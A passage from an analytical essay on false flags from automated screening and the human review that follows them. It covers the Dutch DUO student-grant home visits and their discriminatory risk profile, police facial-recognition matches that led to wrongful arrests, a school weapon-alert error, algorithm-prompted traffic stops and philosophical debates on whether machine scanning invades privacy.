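The findings of abuse are harder to interpret. Based on the percentages in the table, controllers and DUO found abuse in about 60 percent of visits to students of non-European descent and about 17 percent of visits to everyone else. Taken at face value, these rates suggest that staff had good reason to concentrate on the first group and might even have visited too few of them.

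A memo to the minister in Ministerie van OCW's *Vervolgonderzoek CBS en Algorithm Audit naar controle uitwonendenbeurs* (2024) gives three possible explanations. Abuse may have been more common among these students, the outside controllers who made the visits may have been biased, or the earlier over-selection may have inflated the number of findings. Algorithm Audit favours the third explanation and attributes the large number of findings mostly to excessive checking. Excessive checking can explain why so many of the people DUO caught were of non-European descent, but it does not by itself make each visit more likely to end in a finding. DUO's random samples from 2014 and 2017 were too small to show whether one group abused the grant more often.

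The figures could also mean that a visit was worse at clearing some students than others. The way controllers collected evidence makes this plausible.

Controllers needed the student's consent to enter, and refusing was not supposed to affect the grant. But as Amnesty International notes, a student might reasonably fear that refusing would look suspicious, and a controller might well find it suspicious.

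Mohammed never met a controller or a caseworker, and controllers never got inside his home. He had moved in with his uncle to help care for his grandmother. He combined his studies with a full-time internship and work as a taxi driver, and his uncle was also out during the day. Controllers tried the door four times, always in the daytime, then spoke to three neighbours, who said they had never seen "a student" at the address. DUO withdrew about 1,270 euros of his grant and fined him about 635 euros.

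Annelies Vredeveldt, who researches witness testimony at VU Amsterdam, told Erasmus Magazine that the word "student" makes the question leading, since neighbours can't be expected to know who is studying. People asked who lives next door also tend to mention those they see regularly, so they may not think of a man who drives a taxi in the evenings.

Several neighbours who give the same answer are less convincing than they seem. Suppose a neighbour has a 50 percent chance of not having noticed a student who does live next door. If the neighbours' chances are independent, two will both miss him only 25 percent of the time, so two denials are four times as likely if he lives elsewhere as if he lives there. But if both missed him because he is out from morning to night, the second denial adds almost nothing, and the two denials are only about twice as likely if he lives elsewhere. In the case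 of Amir, another student with several jobs, investigators called six times between nine and five and then relied on two neighbours. The court was impressed that the two had independently made nearly identical statements. It did not accept a later statement from one of them that she had misunderstood because her Dutch was poor.

A look inside the home could be just as inconclusive. One court counted it against a Syrian student that he had few belongings in his flat, although he said he could not afford more, paid the rent himself, had the keys, and had a phone that connected automatically to the Wi-Fi. Other judges were stricter with DUO. One rejected a 19-minute visit because that time included the walk from the street to the flat and back. Another rejected a finding based on what a student's younger brother had said, because the brother had a developmental disorder that made him take questions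 literally.

Former controllers told Erasmus Magazine that seeing a student's room sometimes cleared the student at once. One also claimed to always know immediately when a case was fraud. Neither DUO nor the ministry ever evaluated how the controllers worked, so nobody can say how often such confidence was justified.

### A low standard of proof

A low standard of proof raises *u*, the share of false flags that reviewers uphold, because weaker evidence is enough to act against someone.

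Until December 2011, DUO had to prove that a student lived with their parents. Parliament then changed the definition, so that DUO only had to make it "plausible" that the student did not live at the registered address, and could then assume that they lived with their parents. The same law allowed DUO to visit homes and to impose fines, which for a first offence could be up to half the overpaid grant.

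The outcome of Mohammed's case depended on the standard of proof. He challenged the withdrawal of his grant and the fine separately, and a court reached opposite results on the same investigation. It upheld the withdrawal because DUO had made its version plausible and he had no "irrefutable evidence" against it. But because a fine is a punishment, DUO had to demonstrate that he did not live with his uncle. The court found the evidence from the three neighbours insufficient and overturned the fine.

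Students who live with relatives can find it hard to produce irrefutable evidence of their address. They may have no rental contract, and the people who know best where they live are family members. Amir's uncle and mother both confirmed his address, but the court considered their statements subjective. DUO's instructions therefore directed controllers towards the students who would have the most trouble clearing themselves. This could explain part of the gap between 60 and 17 percent, though no study has tested it.

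Karima, whose two registrations did not match, lost her grant without a visit. She pointed out to Amnesty International that her parents lived somewhere else entirely, and that she would also have qualified for the larger grant at her old address in Belgium. A letter asking her to explain the mismatch would probably have been enough to clear her, since the facts needed were not intrusive to ask about.

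### Costs beyond the grant

Students who had to repay money had often already spent it on rent. After DUO accused her, Tahira, a dental assistant, worked extra for a year and a half to cover fixed costs of 600 or 700 euros a month. She told Amnesty International that the stress made her ill enough to need medical treatment. Ghizlan gave up a course in social care for a time because she was afraid of another check. Zahra faced a bill of 13,000 euros, and a court later ordered DUO to pay her several thousand euros for psychological distress.

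The investigations also harmed students by revealing the suspicion to people around them. Neighbours found out when the controllers questioned them, and housemates when the controllers asked to come in. Ghizlan said that the checks bothered the people she lived with and that she felt her landlord was pressing her to move. Investigators can hardly avoid this. Neighbours and employers are useful witnesses because they have no part in the benefit claim, which is also why they would not otherwise have known about it. Even if DUO later cleared the student, a landlord or manager would still know about the visit.

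Students also did not know what would remain on file. Karima was nervous when she applied for the certificate of good conduct she needed for her first job as a doctor, and wondered whether she was now on a list. DUO says that it kept no blacklist, that students got no criminal record and that it did not pass on data about repayments. Within DUO, however, even a wrong finding made another visit more likely, because caseworkers choosing whom to visit looked for a possible repeat offence, among other signs. DUO could also fine repeat offenders up to the full amount of the overpaid grant and exclude them from every kind of student grant.

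### What objections and court cases reveal

According to journalists' figures cited by Amnesty International, more than 6,000 of the almost 10,000 accused students objected to DUO, and one in five succeeded. Students also won a quarter of almost 1,500 court cases. Together, that is roughly 1,600 successful challenges, or about one for every six accusations.

This figure is not an error rate because, as DUO stresses, courts often ruled against it for breaking a procedural rule, not because the student had been living away from home. Zahra won her first case on a procedural point and was left feeling that nobody had said she was honest. The figure may also miss wrong decisions, since thousands of students never objected and some of those who lost, like Amir, maintain that DUO was wrong. The standard of proof was only plausibility, so losing a case does not show that a student had cheated.

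Algorithm Audit found that objections succeeded equally often whatever the student's origin, and saw no bias at this stage. However, the objection procedure could not correct the unequal selection that preceded it. Students of non-European descent made up 86.3 percent of those whom DUO judged to be abusing the grant and 85.2 percent of those who objected, so their share of the group changed little after objections.

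The first public evidence of this pattern came from lawyers who had represented students against DUO. Journalists approached 70 of them, and 32 shared information about 376 court cases. The student had a migrant background in 367 of those cases (98 percent), according to Erasmus Magazine's *Students with migrant background particularly affected in alleged DUO fraud cases*.

The survey had obvious weaknesses. More than half the lawyers did not take part, and those who did classified their own clients. The 376 cases were about a quarter of all 1,463, so the survey alone proves only that at least a quarter of the students who went to court had a migrant background. The right comparison also depends on the year, because DUO later concentrated on vocational students. Students with a European or non-European migration background were 28 percent of all recipients in 2014 but 53 percent of those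 vocational students.

The official figures still supported the lawyers. In each of the four years that Algorithm Audit examined, between 79 and 85 percent of objectors were of non-European descent. The survey may have overstated the proportion, but it correctly pointed to a serious problem. It led the minister to stop using the risk profile within days of an investigation that DUO had at first seen no reason for.

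### The childcare benefits scandal

The student grant checks drew on the government's childcare checks, an older and larger disaster. Erasmus Magazine reports that Ronald Plasterk, then education minister, looked for good practice elsewhere in government when he was planning the student checks around 2009, and took "the sphere of childcare" as an example. He proposed fines and put the burden of proof on students.

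Parents in the Netherlands can claim a benefit towards the cost of childcare, which the tax authorities administered. Politicians worried about widespread fraud, and the government made enforcement harsher and more automated. In 2013 the tax authorities introduced a model that scored claims for risk. A 2021 Amnesty International report found that "non-Dutch nationality" was one of the criteria, so people without a Dutch passport were more likely to be investigated. The model's self-learning element also led it to focus on lower-income households. Single parents were among those most affected.

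DUO's rule discriminated indirectly, through characteristics that happened to be related to origin, while the childcare model discriminated directly, because nationality itself raised the score. *Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026), a research report from Eindhoven University of Technology, names both as well-known Dutch examples and notes that the tax authorities' approach to fraud affected parents of non-Dutch origin more severely.

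The Dutch tax authorities were severe with parents who had made a small mistake or left out paperwork, and with some who had done nothing wrong. This severity made the biased selection of parents for investigation much more damaging. The scandal affected tens of thousands of people, and many had to pay back money they did not owe. The Dutch cabinet resigned over it in January 2021.

Better reviewing cannot fix this weakness. An official who finds that a form is incomplete may be factually correct, but if the rules treat an incomplete form much like fraud, that accuracy does not help the parent. A closer search of the file only makes finding an omission more likely. The longer an investigation lasts and the more documents it requires, the more chances an honest person has to make a mistake. Karima's unchanged address was the same kind of mistake.

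Erasmus Magazine asked DUO in 2023 what it had changed after the scandal. A manager replied that the agency had tested its approach and had not needed to change it. A year later, the parliamentary committee investigating government fraud policy warned that something similar could happen again, as NL Times reported.

### The case for visiting people at home

DUO had serious reasons for its checks. Before 2012 a student could collect thousands of euros by giving a false address, and the government's estimate of the annual loss rose from 27 million euros to between 40 and 55 million. Staff described flats with dozens of registered students and only a few beds, and families who had registered their children at each other's addresses. Visits revealed this more clearly than any register would have.

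The agency and the ministry also had figures to show that selecting students for visits worked. DUO found abuse among 3.6 percent of students in a random sample from 2014 and 3.8 percent in one from 2017. Among students selected by the score and the caseworkers, it found abuse in 38.9 percent of cases in 2014 and 35.3 percent in 2019. The ministry concluded that selection was about ten times as effective as random sampling.

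This benefits honest students. At a rate of 3.6 percent, controllers making random checks would find one case of abuse for about every 27 students they disturbed without finding any. At 38.9 percent, the number is between one and two.

The comparison assumes that DUO's findings were correct, but DUO made them under the low standard of proof. False findings would have inflated both rates, and probably the rate for selected students more, because the instructions favoured selecting people who could not easily document where they lived. The true advantage of selection may therefore have been smaller than tenfold, though mistakes are unlikely to explain all of such a large difference.

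It is also hard to show that the checks saved money. Repayments and fines peaked at 4.8 million euros in 2014 and later fell to a few hundred thousand a year. DUO argued that the main benefit was deterrence, because students who know about the visits are less likely to cheat. That may be true, but DUO had never evaluated its policy in writing. Random visits that everyone knows about could also deter cheating, without a biased selection that makes some groups feel the checks are meant for them.

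Visits can clear some innocent people. In 2014 they cleared 1,570 students, many of whom would have been worse off if DUO had decided without a visit. But these students needed clearing only because staff had selected them, and controllers could not clear someone who was out. When controllers don't find the student, they go to the neighbours, whose answers can then become the main evidence against someone nobody has spoken to.

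### Random checks since 2023

In June 2023 the minister stopped the use of the risk profile and told DUO to choose students at random. He also required DUO to let students provide further information after a visit and to consider it. Under the new arrangements DUO withdrew the grant in only 0.54 percent of the cases it investigated, according to figures the ministry gave Amnesty International in 2024.

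The ministry regards this as proof that random selection is ineffective. At that rate, controllers would make about 184 fruitless visits for every one that led to a withdrawal, a heavy burden on honest people even if the agency spreads it fairly.

But the rate is also much lower than the 3.6 and 3.8 percent that DUO found in its earlier random samples. Cheating may have become rarer, and the population changed when the grant returned to higher education in September 2023. The rate may also have fallen because students could now explain themselves before DUO decided. If that explains any of the fall, some of what DUO had counted as abuse in earlier years was not abuse. The ministry's figures cannot separate these explanations, because the selection method and the procedure changed at the same time.

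In October 2024 a district court annulled a withdrawal because DUO had used a discriminatory risk profile to select the student for investigation. This was apparently the first time a court had examined how a student was selected.

The Dutch are still debating filters. Amnesty International has reported similar discriminatory systems in France and Denmark, and it wants governments to treat risk profiling as forbidden unless they can guarantee that it does not discriminate. The state commission on discrimination, which the Netherlands set up after the childcare scandal, wants to end such profiling altogether. According to Advalvas' *Stop met DUO-achtige opsporing van fraude* (2026), the commission explains in its final report that filters based on postcode, education or income can easily introduce a forbidden distinction. The commission also thinks it is not enough to step in only after the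 harm is done.

A more modest change would be to start with the least intrusive check. In October 2023 the minister acknowledged that home visits invade the privacy of students and the people they live with, and announced a pilot in which a small group could send in documents first. If the documents showed that a student lived at the registered address, DUO could skip the visit. This would not help everyone, since a student who stays with an uncle may have little to send. But someone with a rental contract or a simple explanation could provide it before any visit, a chance DUO had not given Maureen, Mohammed or Amir.

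## Police matches and alerts that lead to stops and arrests

Police forces that use facial recognition have a rule to protect people whom the software picks out by mistake. An officer must treat a match as a lead, not evidence, and find something else that connects the person to the crime before acting on it. The rule requires more of officers than DUO required of its caseworkers, because officers must look for facts the software did not have.

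The rule matters most in *retrospective* facial recognition, in which police compare a picture from a crime, such as a still from a security camera, with stored photographs of people they have arrested. The Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition* (2023), a factsheet from Britain's interior ministry, describes two human checks. A trained operator reviews any possible match. The investigating officer then reviews it, considers the other evidence and follows up all reasonable inquiries.

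These checks are necessary even if the software is excellent. The Police National Database holds more than 16.5 million facial records, according to POST, the British Parliament's science and technology office. Even if police set the software strictly enough to wrongly match only one in a million pairs of different people, a search of the whole database would produce 16 or 17 false matches. If the offender's photograph is not in the database, everyone matched is innocent. If it is there and the software finds it, each person matched has on average about a 6 percent chance of being the offender.

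Police can shorten the list, for example by searching only for men. But a similarity score measures how alike two photographs are, not how likely they are to show the same person.

### How a lead gains authority

Several people handle a match before an arrest, and each may pass on less information than they received. The operator sees the original picture, a list of similar faces and a score for each. An analyst may then choose one face, which is hard to do well when the faces look very similar. The investigator may receive only a name, without the other candidates or any warning that the original picture was blurred.

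The investigator will then find that the named person has a police record. This does not make the match more likely to be correct, because everyone in a database of custody photographs has been arrested at least once, but it can be mistaken for confirmation.

Showing the person's photograph to a witness can mislead for a similar reason. Suppose a witness would pick the real offender from a set of photographs 60 percent of the time, and any particular innocent stranger 6 percent of the time. If the suspect was not chosen for his looks, a pick by the witness raises the odds that he is guilty tenfold. But the software chose this suspect because he looks like the offender. If the witness would pick an innocent lookalike 40 percent of the time, the odds rise by a factor of only 1.5. Both results would appear in the police file as a positive identification by a witness.

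The arresting officers may belong to another force, and they usually have a warrant or a request from colleagues rather than the two photographs that the software matched. A judge may see only a sworn statement that investigators identified the suspect. Laperruque (2026) writes in *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* that US police have hidden the role of facial recognition from courts and defendants for years. In a training presentation, the Chicago police advised officers, "Do not let the software become exculpatory evidence."

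American prosecutors have to disclose exculpatory evidence, which is evidence that helps the accused. A list of other people who resembled the offender could qualify. If the defence never learns about the list, it can't ask why police chose the accused from it. By the time the case reaches the defence, several officials have acted on it, so it looks well supported, although it may still rest on one comparison of two photographs.

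### Most false matches go no further

Scottish police can fairly say that most of their face searches give investigators no lead. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review* counted 81 positive matches from 4,006 searches, or about 2 percent. Of these matches, 57 came from the Police National Database and 24 from a separate database of child abuse images.

In England and Wales, by contrast, the software returned at least one possible match in 74 percent of searches in the year to March 2026, according to CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026). CaraComp, which sells face comparison software, attributes the figure to the police inspectorate. The two percentages come from different forces and probably count different things, so they can't be compared directly, but they are consistent with operators rejecting most of what the software returns. A person whose match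 is rejected after a few seconds never hears about it and loses very little.

The searches also help to solve crimes. According to the Home Office factsheet, identifications that used to take police about 14 days can now take minutes. Faster identification can help innocent people too, if it ends an investigation before they become suspects.

The government makes a similar case for *live* facial recognition, in which cameras compare passers-by with a list of wanted people. According to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, led to 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026, including arrests of people wanted for rape and kidnap. Overall crime in the area was 10.5 percent lower than the year before, but a before-and-after comparison in one place cannot show that the cameras caused the fall.

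Even a correct match can lead police to stop someone who has done nothing wrong. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, also in London, police used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven of them for breaking the conditions they live under. The software had identified the other 79 correctly, but police had no reason to arrest them. Many people will think the seven arrests justify the other stops, but the accuracy of the matches is little help in judging how many of the stops were necessary.

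Without facial recognition, police would rely more on witnesses and on officers who think they recognise a face, and both make mistakes. A fair test would compare wrongful arrests per solved crime with and without the software, but none of these figures allow that comparison.

### What British inspectors found in 2026

In December 2025 the British government published tests showing bias in the algorithm that police used for retrospective searches. Police chiefs answered that human safeguards would deal with it, and the police were confident that their existing training and working practices protected the public, according to a government summary, *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5*. The government still asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to check.

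In their November 2026 report, the inspectors found that some investigators "didn't know that [retrospective facial recognition] results were intelligence rather than evidence" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests*, 2026, drawing on the Guardian's reporting). Some investigators did not make enough other inquiries before acting on a possible match. In a small number of cases, officers relied so heavily on the result that they took inappropriate action.

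These officers did not know, or did not follow, the rule that was supposed to prevent a bad comparison from causing harm, though they were not bad at comparing faces. Pete Fussey, a professor at the University of Southampton who has advised police on facial recognition, pointed out that the law requires meaningful human scrutiny, yet the report described investigators accepting the computer's suggestions without question.

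"A small number of cases" is hard to interpret without knowing how many cases the inspectors examined. CaraComp reports 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to March 2026, up from about 250,000 in 2024 according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*. If 74 percent returned a possible match, that is about 216,000 searches. If police acted wrongly on one in every 1,000 of these, they would affect about 216 innocent people a year. That rate is invented, but the example shows how a failure can be rare in the files inspectors read and still harm many people.

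The inspectors also found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. An investigator who accepts matches without checking them passes on all of this bias. The police chiefs' answer therefore depended on inquiries that some investigators were not making.

Better software will not remove every ethnic disparity in police face scans, because officers sometimes choose whom to scan before the software is used. South Wales Police officers, for example, photograph people to establish who they are. Bot Mutiny reports that ethnic minority people made up 24 percent of those the officers selected for these scans in 2025, compared with about 7 percent of the population.

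Some users made matters worse by uploading blurred images or images with several faces, which make a reliable match less likely. Forces had also kept custody photographs that they should have deleted. Each search compares the offender with everyone in the database, so a person whose photograph police should have deleted years ago can still become a suspect in any search.

Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, has found similar weaknesses. Forces met its standards in some areas, but "compliance remains inconsistent overall", it said in a statement quoted in Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*. The ICO wanted better training, clearer responsibility among senior officers, and proper records of where images come from and who receives them. Compliance was better for live facial recognition than for retrospective searches, according to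 Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*. This may be because live cameras operate in public and attract protests, while retrospective searches are done at a desk.

A week before the inspectors reported, the Home Office announced that it would replace the patchwork of rules with a specific law. Its *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) promises a new independent body with powers to monitor forces, enforce standards and, in extreme cases, ask a court to stop a force from using the technology. The government also plans compulsory independent bias tests and a legal code of practice. From 2027, forces will be able to adopt a new algorithm for retrospective searches, which the Home Office describes as highly accurate and without bias.

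A better algorithm would help a great deal. But the plan's most specific restriction, that police should use the technology only when they believe wanted people could be in an area, applies to live cameras. It would not protect someone whom a detective matches to an old photograph. That person's protection depends largely on whether the code will require investigators to record what other evidence they found before an arrest, and the government has not written the code yet.

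### Jalil Richardson's 86 days in jail

Police arrested Jalil Richardson after a facial recognition match, even though other evidence pointed away from him. Lancaster (2026) reports in *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* that a man in Jacksonville, Florida, bought a car in April 2025 from someone he had met in a grocery store car park. The buyer found out that the car was stolen and told the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office. Investigators ran an image of the seller from the store's surveillance footage through facial recognition software, which flagged Richardson as an 85 percent match.

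The 85 percent figure was not the probability that Richardson sold the car, and someone else in the database might have resembled the seller just as closely.

Richardson lived in Charlotte, North Carolina, 400 miles away. The distance did not prove his innocence, but it made him a less likely suspect than a local man with the same score. Investigators should have looked for some sign that he had been in Florida, and finding none could have helped clear him.

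Time cards from Richardson's employer were much stronger evidence. They showed that he was at work when the seller was in Jacksonville with the stolen car. Investigators could have asked for them before seeking an arrest, which would have been far less intrusive than a Dutch home visit. If they doubted the time cards, they could have asked his colleagues whether he had been there.

Police arrested him in North Carolina, where he spent 33 days in jail before his transfer to Florida. Jacksonville held him for another 53 days. The same time cards could have cleared him at any point during those 86 days. Prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2026, more than a year after the sale. Richardson says that by then he had lost his job, his house and custody of two of his children.

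Prosecutors eventually reached the right answer. Each day in jail was a disaster for Richardson, but the delay had little effect on the officials on the case, so they had no strong reason to call his employer that day rather than the next month.

Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, reports on another innocent man caught up in an investigation by Jacksonville sheriff's officers. The 38-year-old, whom Payne calls Nick, lost his freedom and $45,000, and a court order separated him from his daughter. A judge later ordered the authorities to expunge the case, or erase its official record, but at least one police report containing the accusation survived.

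A third man, Robert Dillon, came under suspicion after someone tried to lure a child away from a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach. An investigator at the sheriff's office ran grainy surveillance images through the facial recognition software, but the Jacksonville Beach police, a separate department, built the case against him. Police arrested Dillon eight months after the 2023 match, according to Waagmeester's *Florida law enforcement relied too heavily on AI, falsely arrested a suspect* (2026). He told police that he had been more than 300 miles away, according to WDEF's *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026).

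Urgency is a weak excuse for an arrest on thin evidence after eight months, though it can sometimes excuse one made sooner, especially when a child may be in danger. Dividing the work between two forces may have contributed, since an investigator at one force ran the search without having to justify an arrest, and officers from the other made the arrest. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group, sued the city of Jacksonville Beach over the case in June 2026.

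Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) apparently does the opposite of what the rule requires. ICE officers can scan people's faces in the street with an app called Mobile Fortify. Laperruque quotes Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, who said ICE officials had told him that a match is a "definitive" determination of a person's status. By his account, an officer may ignore a birth certificate showing American citizenship if the app identifies the person as a foreigner. If he is right, a wrongly flagged citizen might not be able to clear themselves even with the best evidence they have.

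### Why the number of wrongful arrests is unknown

The ACLU has identified at least 15 people in the United States, including Richardson and Dillon, whom police have arrested since 2019 because of bad face matches. Laperruque counts at least three cases reported in the past year in which someone spent months in jail. The ACLU's count includes only cases that have come to light, and there are good reasons to expect that many do not, so comparing it with the large number of searches police make probably understates how often these arrests happen.

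To challenge the match, a wrongly arrested person first has to learn that software was involved, which police may not mention. They then need proof of where they were and a lawyer or reporter willing to pursue the case. Richardson had time cards, but someone who had been home alone would have had much more trouble and might have accepted a plea deal to get out of jail sooner. The records would then show a guilty person whom facial recognition had helped to catch.

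To calculate an error rate, researchers would need to know how many arrests followed a face match and how many of those people were innocent. The inspectors found that officers don't always record their use of the software, so British forces can't reliably supply even the first number. Scottish police had no specific policy on retrospective image searches, according to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner. Without good figures, neither critics nor police can show how common wrongful arrests are.

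The error rate also depends on whether wrong alerts are divided by the number of faces scanned or by the number of alerts. Bot Mutiny describes a five-month trial of live facial recognition in Western Australia that scanned 1,380,882 faces and led to 122 arrests and nine incorrect alerts. That is one wrong alert for every 153,000 faces, but an officer who receives an alert needs to know how often alerts are wrong. If each arrest followed its own alert, there were at least 131 alerts, and up to 7 percent of them were wrong, which is still a good result. Civil Liberties Australia disputes how the police calculated their error rate.

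### An alert that staff had already cancelled

In all of these cases a reviewer either made a mistake or reached the right answer too late. A school in Baltimore County, Maryland, had a different problem in October 2025. Software that scans the school's camera footage for weapons flagged a student holding a crisp packet. The school system's security staff looked at the images, saw no gun and cancelled the alert.

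The principal had also received the alert and did not realise that staff had cancelled it. She contacted the police officer assigned to the school, who called for support. Officers arrived with guns drawn, handcuffed the student, searched him and found nothing.

The earlier formula for the number of people wrongly acted against would give zero here, because the reviewers upheld no false flags. But the formula assumes that clearing a flag stops the action. At this school, the alert led one group to check whether there was a gun while another prepared to respond, and the second group did not learn the result in time.

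Alerting everyone at once makes sense because, if the student had really had a gun, people could have died while the alert waited for a reviewer. But checking an image takes seconds, so a school could send the alert to the security staff first and to the principal only if they uphold it, or after a short fixed delay if nobody has looked. If the school prefers to alert everyone at once, the cancellation has to reach everyone who received the alert, including any police already on their way. Otherwise, frightened armed officers can still endanger a student with a crisp packet, even if the security log correctly records the cancellation.

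### Drivers flagged for their routes or spending

Face matches and gun alerts concern a particular crime or danger, but some American agencies now use software to find people whose ordinary behaviour looks unusual. The US Border Patrol uses software to search its huge collection of licence plate camera records for suspicious driving patterns, as Laperruque describes. Officers then pull over the drivers it flags. The ACLU has listed similar stops by Border Patrol and police in California, Michigan, Texas and Wisconsin.

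In September 2025, an officer who claimed to be from the FBI pulled over a woman on a road trip through several states. He told her that software had flagged her driving pattern as suspicious. The Department of Homeland Security has "Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams", which pick people for stops and searches based on patterns in their financial activity.

A flag like this is as hard to disprove as a benefit risk score, because it does not accuse the driver of anything specific. Very few drivers are likely to be smuggling anything, so most flags will probably be wrong. If one driver in 10,000 is a smuggler, and the software is 100 times as likely to flag a smuggler as anyone else, about 99 of every 100 drivers it flags will be innocent of smuggling.

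Officers can find out which drivers are innocent only by stopping them, asking questions and perhaps searching the car. These checks intrude on the people they clear, as the visits to Dutch students did.

Sometimes the officer has no way to judge the flag. ICE uses a tool called ELITE, made by the data company Palantir, which maps where possible targets for deportation live and gives each address a confidence score. In an Oregon case, a deportation officer testified that a lead from the tool had prompted the raid at issue. A person may have approved the raid, but the officer, who compared the tool to Google Maps, could not have judged the lead without knowing what information the tool's recommendations came from.

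Police may also hide the flag through *parallel construction*, in which they conceal how an investigation began and give another, lawful explanation. An officer who wants to stop a flagged car can follow it until the driver fails to signal or drifts over a line, then record only the traffic offence. Laperruque writes that police used parallel construction in all of the driving stops the ACLU describes and in the stop based on financial activity. The real reasons came out only because drivers asked questions or through later court proceedings.

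Police can argue that, without secrecy, smugglers would learn which patterns attract attention and change their routes. But a judge can't assess a flag that isn't in the file. American courts also generally accept a stop if the driver broke a traffic rule, whatever the officer's motive, so the judge may have no reason to ask about anything else.

Most wrongly flagged drivers will never come before a judge. If officers find drugs in the car, a prosecution will probably follow, and a defence lawyer may ask why they chose that car. If they find nothing, the driver goes home with a warning about signalling and is unlikely to learn that there was a flag to complain about. Courts therefore see mainly the stops in which the software was right.

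## Whether being read by a person is a greater intrusion than being scanned

Licence plate cameras record far more drivers than officers stop, and people disagree about whether the drivers who aren't stopped have lost any privacy. The disagreement matters more for private photographs and messages. Technology companies scan these in enormous numbers, and their staff look at the few that software flags. AI companies do the same with chats. If scanning alone doesn't reduce anyone's privacy, the intrusion begins when a reviewer opens the file. Human review, which is supposed to protect people who are wrongly flagged, would then also be what invades their privacy.

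### The argument that machines cannot invade privacy

Richard Posner, then a US federal appeals judge, gave a well-known version of this argument in *Our Domestic Intelligence Crisis* (2005), a Washington Post article. The press had just revealed that the National Security Agency was wiretapping Americans without warrants. Posner wrote that "machine collection and processing of data cannot, as such, invade privacy", because a computer is not a sentient being. Computers searched the data for names, addresses and phone numbers that might matter, so intelligence officers never saw most of it. On this view, a good filter protects privacy because it reduces how much people read.

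American intelligence officials have reasoned similarly. James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, compared the NSA's stored data to a library in which staff open very few of the books. *Surveillance by Algorithm*, on the blog Schneier on Security, criticises the official position that the agency has "collected" only the books it opens. It argues that a friend with thousands of books at home has collected all of them, including the ones he hasn't read.

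Daniel Solove, a law professor who studies privacy, argued in a reply on TeachPrivacy that Posner had contradicted himself. In a court opinion the year before, Posner had written that disclosing a patient's medical record would invade privacy even if nobody could tell whose it was. But the two positions are compatible if the intrusion comes from a person reading the material, because people would have read the medical records. If a company hides a user's name from a content moderator, the intrusion might be smaller, but on Posner's view the moderator would still be intruding.

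Müller (2009), in *Would You Mind Being Watched by Machines?*, agrees that privacy is lost only when someone understands the information, but argues that automated surveillance still invades it. If the machine understands what it analyses, it has invaded privacy. If it does not, pattern-matching produces too many false flags to act on directly, so a person has to finish the analysis and invades privacy by doing so.

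This argument works for people who are flagged but not for everyone else. If the software passes over a message, nobody finishes analysing it, so Posner can answer that its sender has lost nothing. Müller also assumed that almost everyone agreed computers understood nothing. Language models can now summarise a message and explain why it looks worrying, which gives an organisation much of what a human reader would, whether or not the model understands the message.

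Müller argues that a flag from pattern-matching is not a good enough reason for a person to look. In 2006 an American database of terrorism suspects held 325,000 names, which officials said belonged to more than 200,000 people, and Müller thought almost all of them were innocent. If most flags are false, a flag may not justify opening someone's letters, even though opening them is the only way to check whether the flag is right.

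### Harm to people whose messages nobody reads

Solove replied that Posner's argument, taken to its extreme, would let the government put cameras in every home as long as only computers watched. In *“I’ve Got Nothing to Hide” and Other Misunderstandings of Privacy* (2007), Solove traces the mistake to the idea that privacy is only about keeping secrets. Surveillance of lawful activity can discourage people from speaking freely or joining unpopular groups, which lawyers call a *chilling effect*. This harms everyone, since even people who were never afraid hear fewer opinions.

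Solove describes other harms that do not depend on anyone having a secret. An organisation can combine harmless facts into a revealing picture, or use information for a purpose the person never agreed to. It can also keep people from knowing or correcting what it holds about them, which he calls *exclusion*. He compares this to Kafka's *The Trial*, in which a court uses information about a man and gives him no part in the process. The American drivers whom police stopped on a pretext were in much the same position.

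Solove admits that chilling effects are hard to prove and that surveillance probably does not inhibit most people. He does not mention that people presumably fear a scan because of what it might lead to, such as a stranger reading their messages or the police coming to the door. A scan that could never lead to anything would be much less frightening, so part of the harm he attributes to scanning comes from the prospect of review.

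The philosopher Kevin Macnish offers a way to keep the best part of both arguments. In *Government Surveillance and Why Defining Privacy Matters in a Post-Snowden World* (2018), he imagines leaving his diary in a coffee shop and returning half an hour later to find it on a stranger's table. If she has not opened it, he has lost control of the diary but not his privacy. She can still harm him by pretending to have read it and demanding £100,000 for her silence. Macnish thinks this would be worse than reading it and doing nothing more.

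He concludes that scanning and storing people's messages can harm them seriously even though it does not invade their privacy. Whoever holds the messages decides whether to open them and may benefit from doing so, while the harm falls on the writers. The writers can't tell whether anyone has looked, so it is prudent for them to act as if someone has.

### What the two views imply for someone who is cleared

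In the earlier worked example, an agency screened 99,000 innocent people and flagged 1,980 of them, and its reviewers cleared 1,584 of those flagged. On Posner's view, the 1,980 lost some privacy and the other 97,020 lost none. Better reviewers would not change this count, because reviewers read every flagged person's file, including those of the people they clear.

For Posner, a reviewer who clears someone has read that person's private information for nothing. Nobody can undo the reading, so the best protection is a filter that produces fewer false flags.

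For Solove, the scan may already have harmed all 99,000, and review further harms the 1,980. A better filter would help only if the agency improved it without collecting more about everyone, but collecting more is often the easiest way to make software more accurate. On Solove's view, cleared people would also want to know that someone had read their file, to correct any mistakes in it, and to stop other organizations from using it. Müller quotes guidelines from a 1973 report to the US government that set out similar rights and prohibit record systems whose existence is secret.

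Someone who was flagged and then cleared has good reason to accept both accounts. Posner is right that having a person read a private message is a separate and usually greater intrusion than having it scanned. The intrusion also continues after the reader closes the file, as Solove argues.

### What camera operators see

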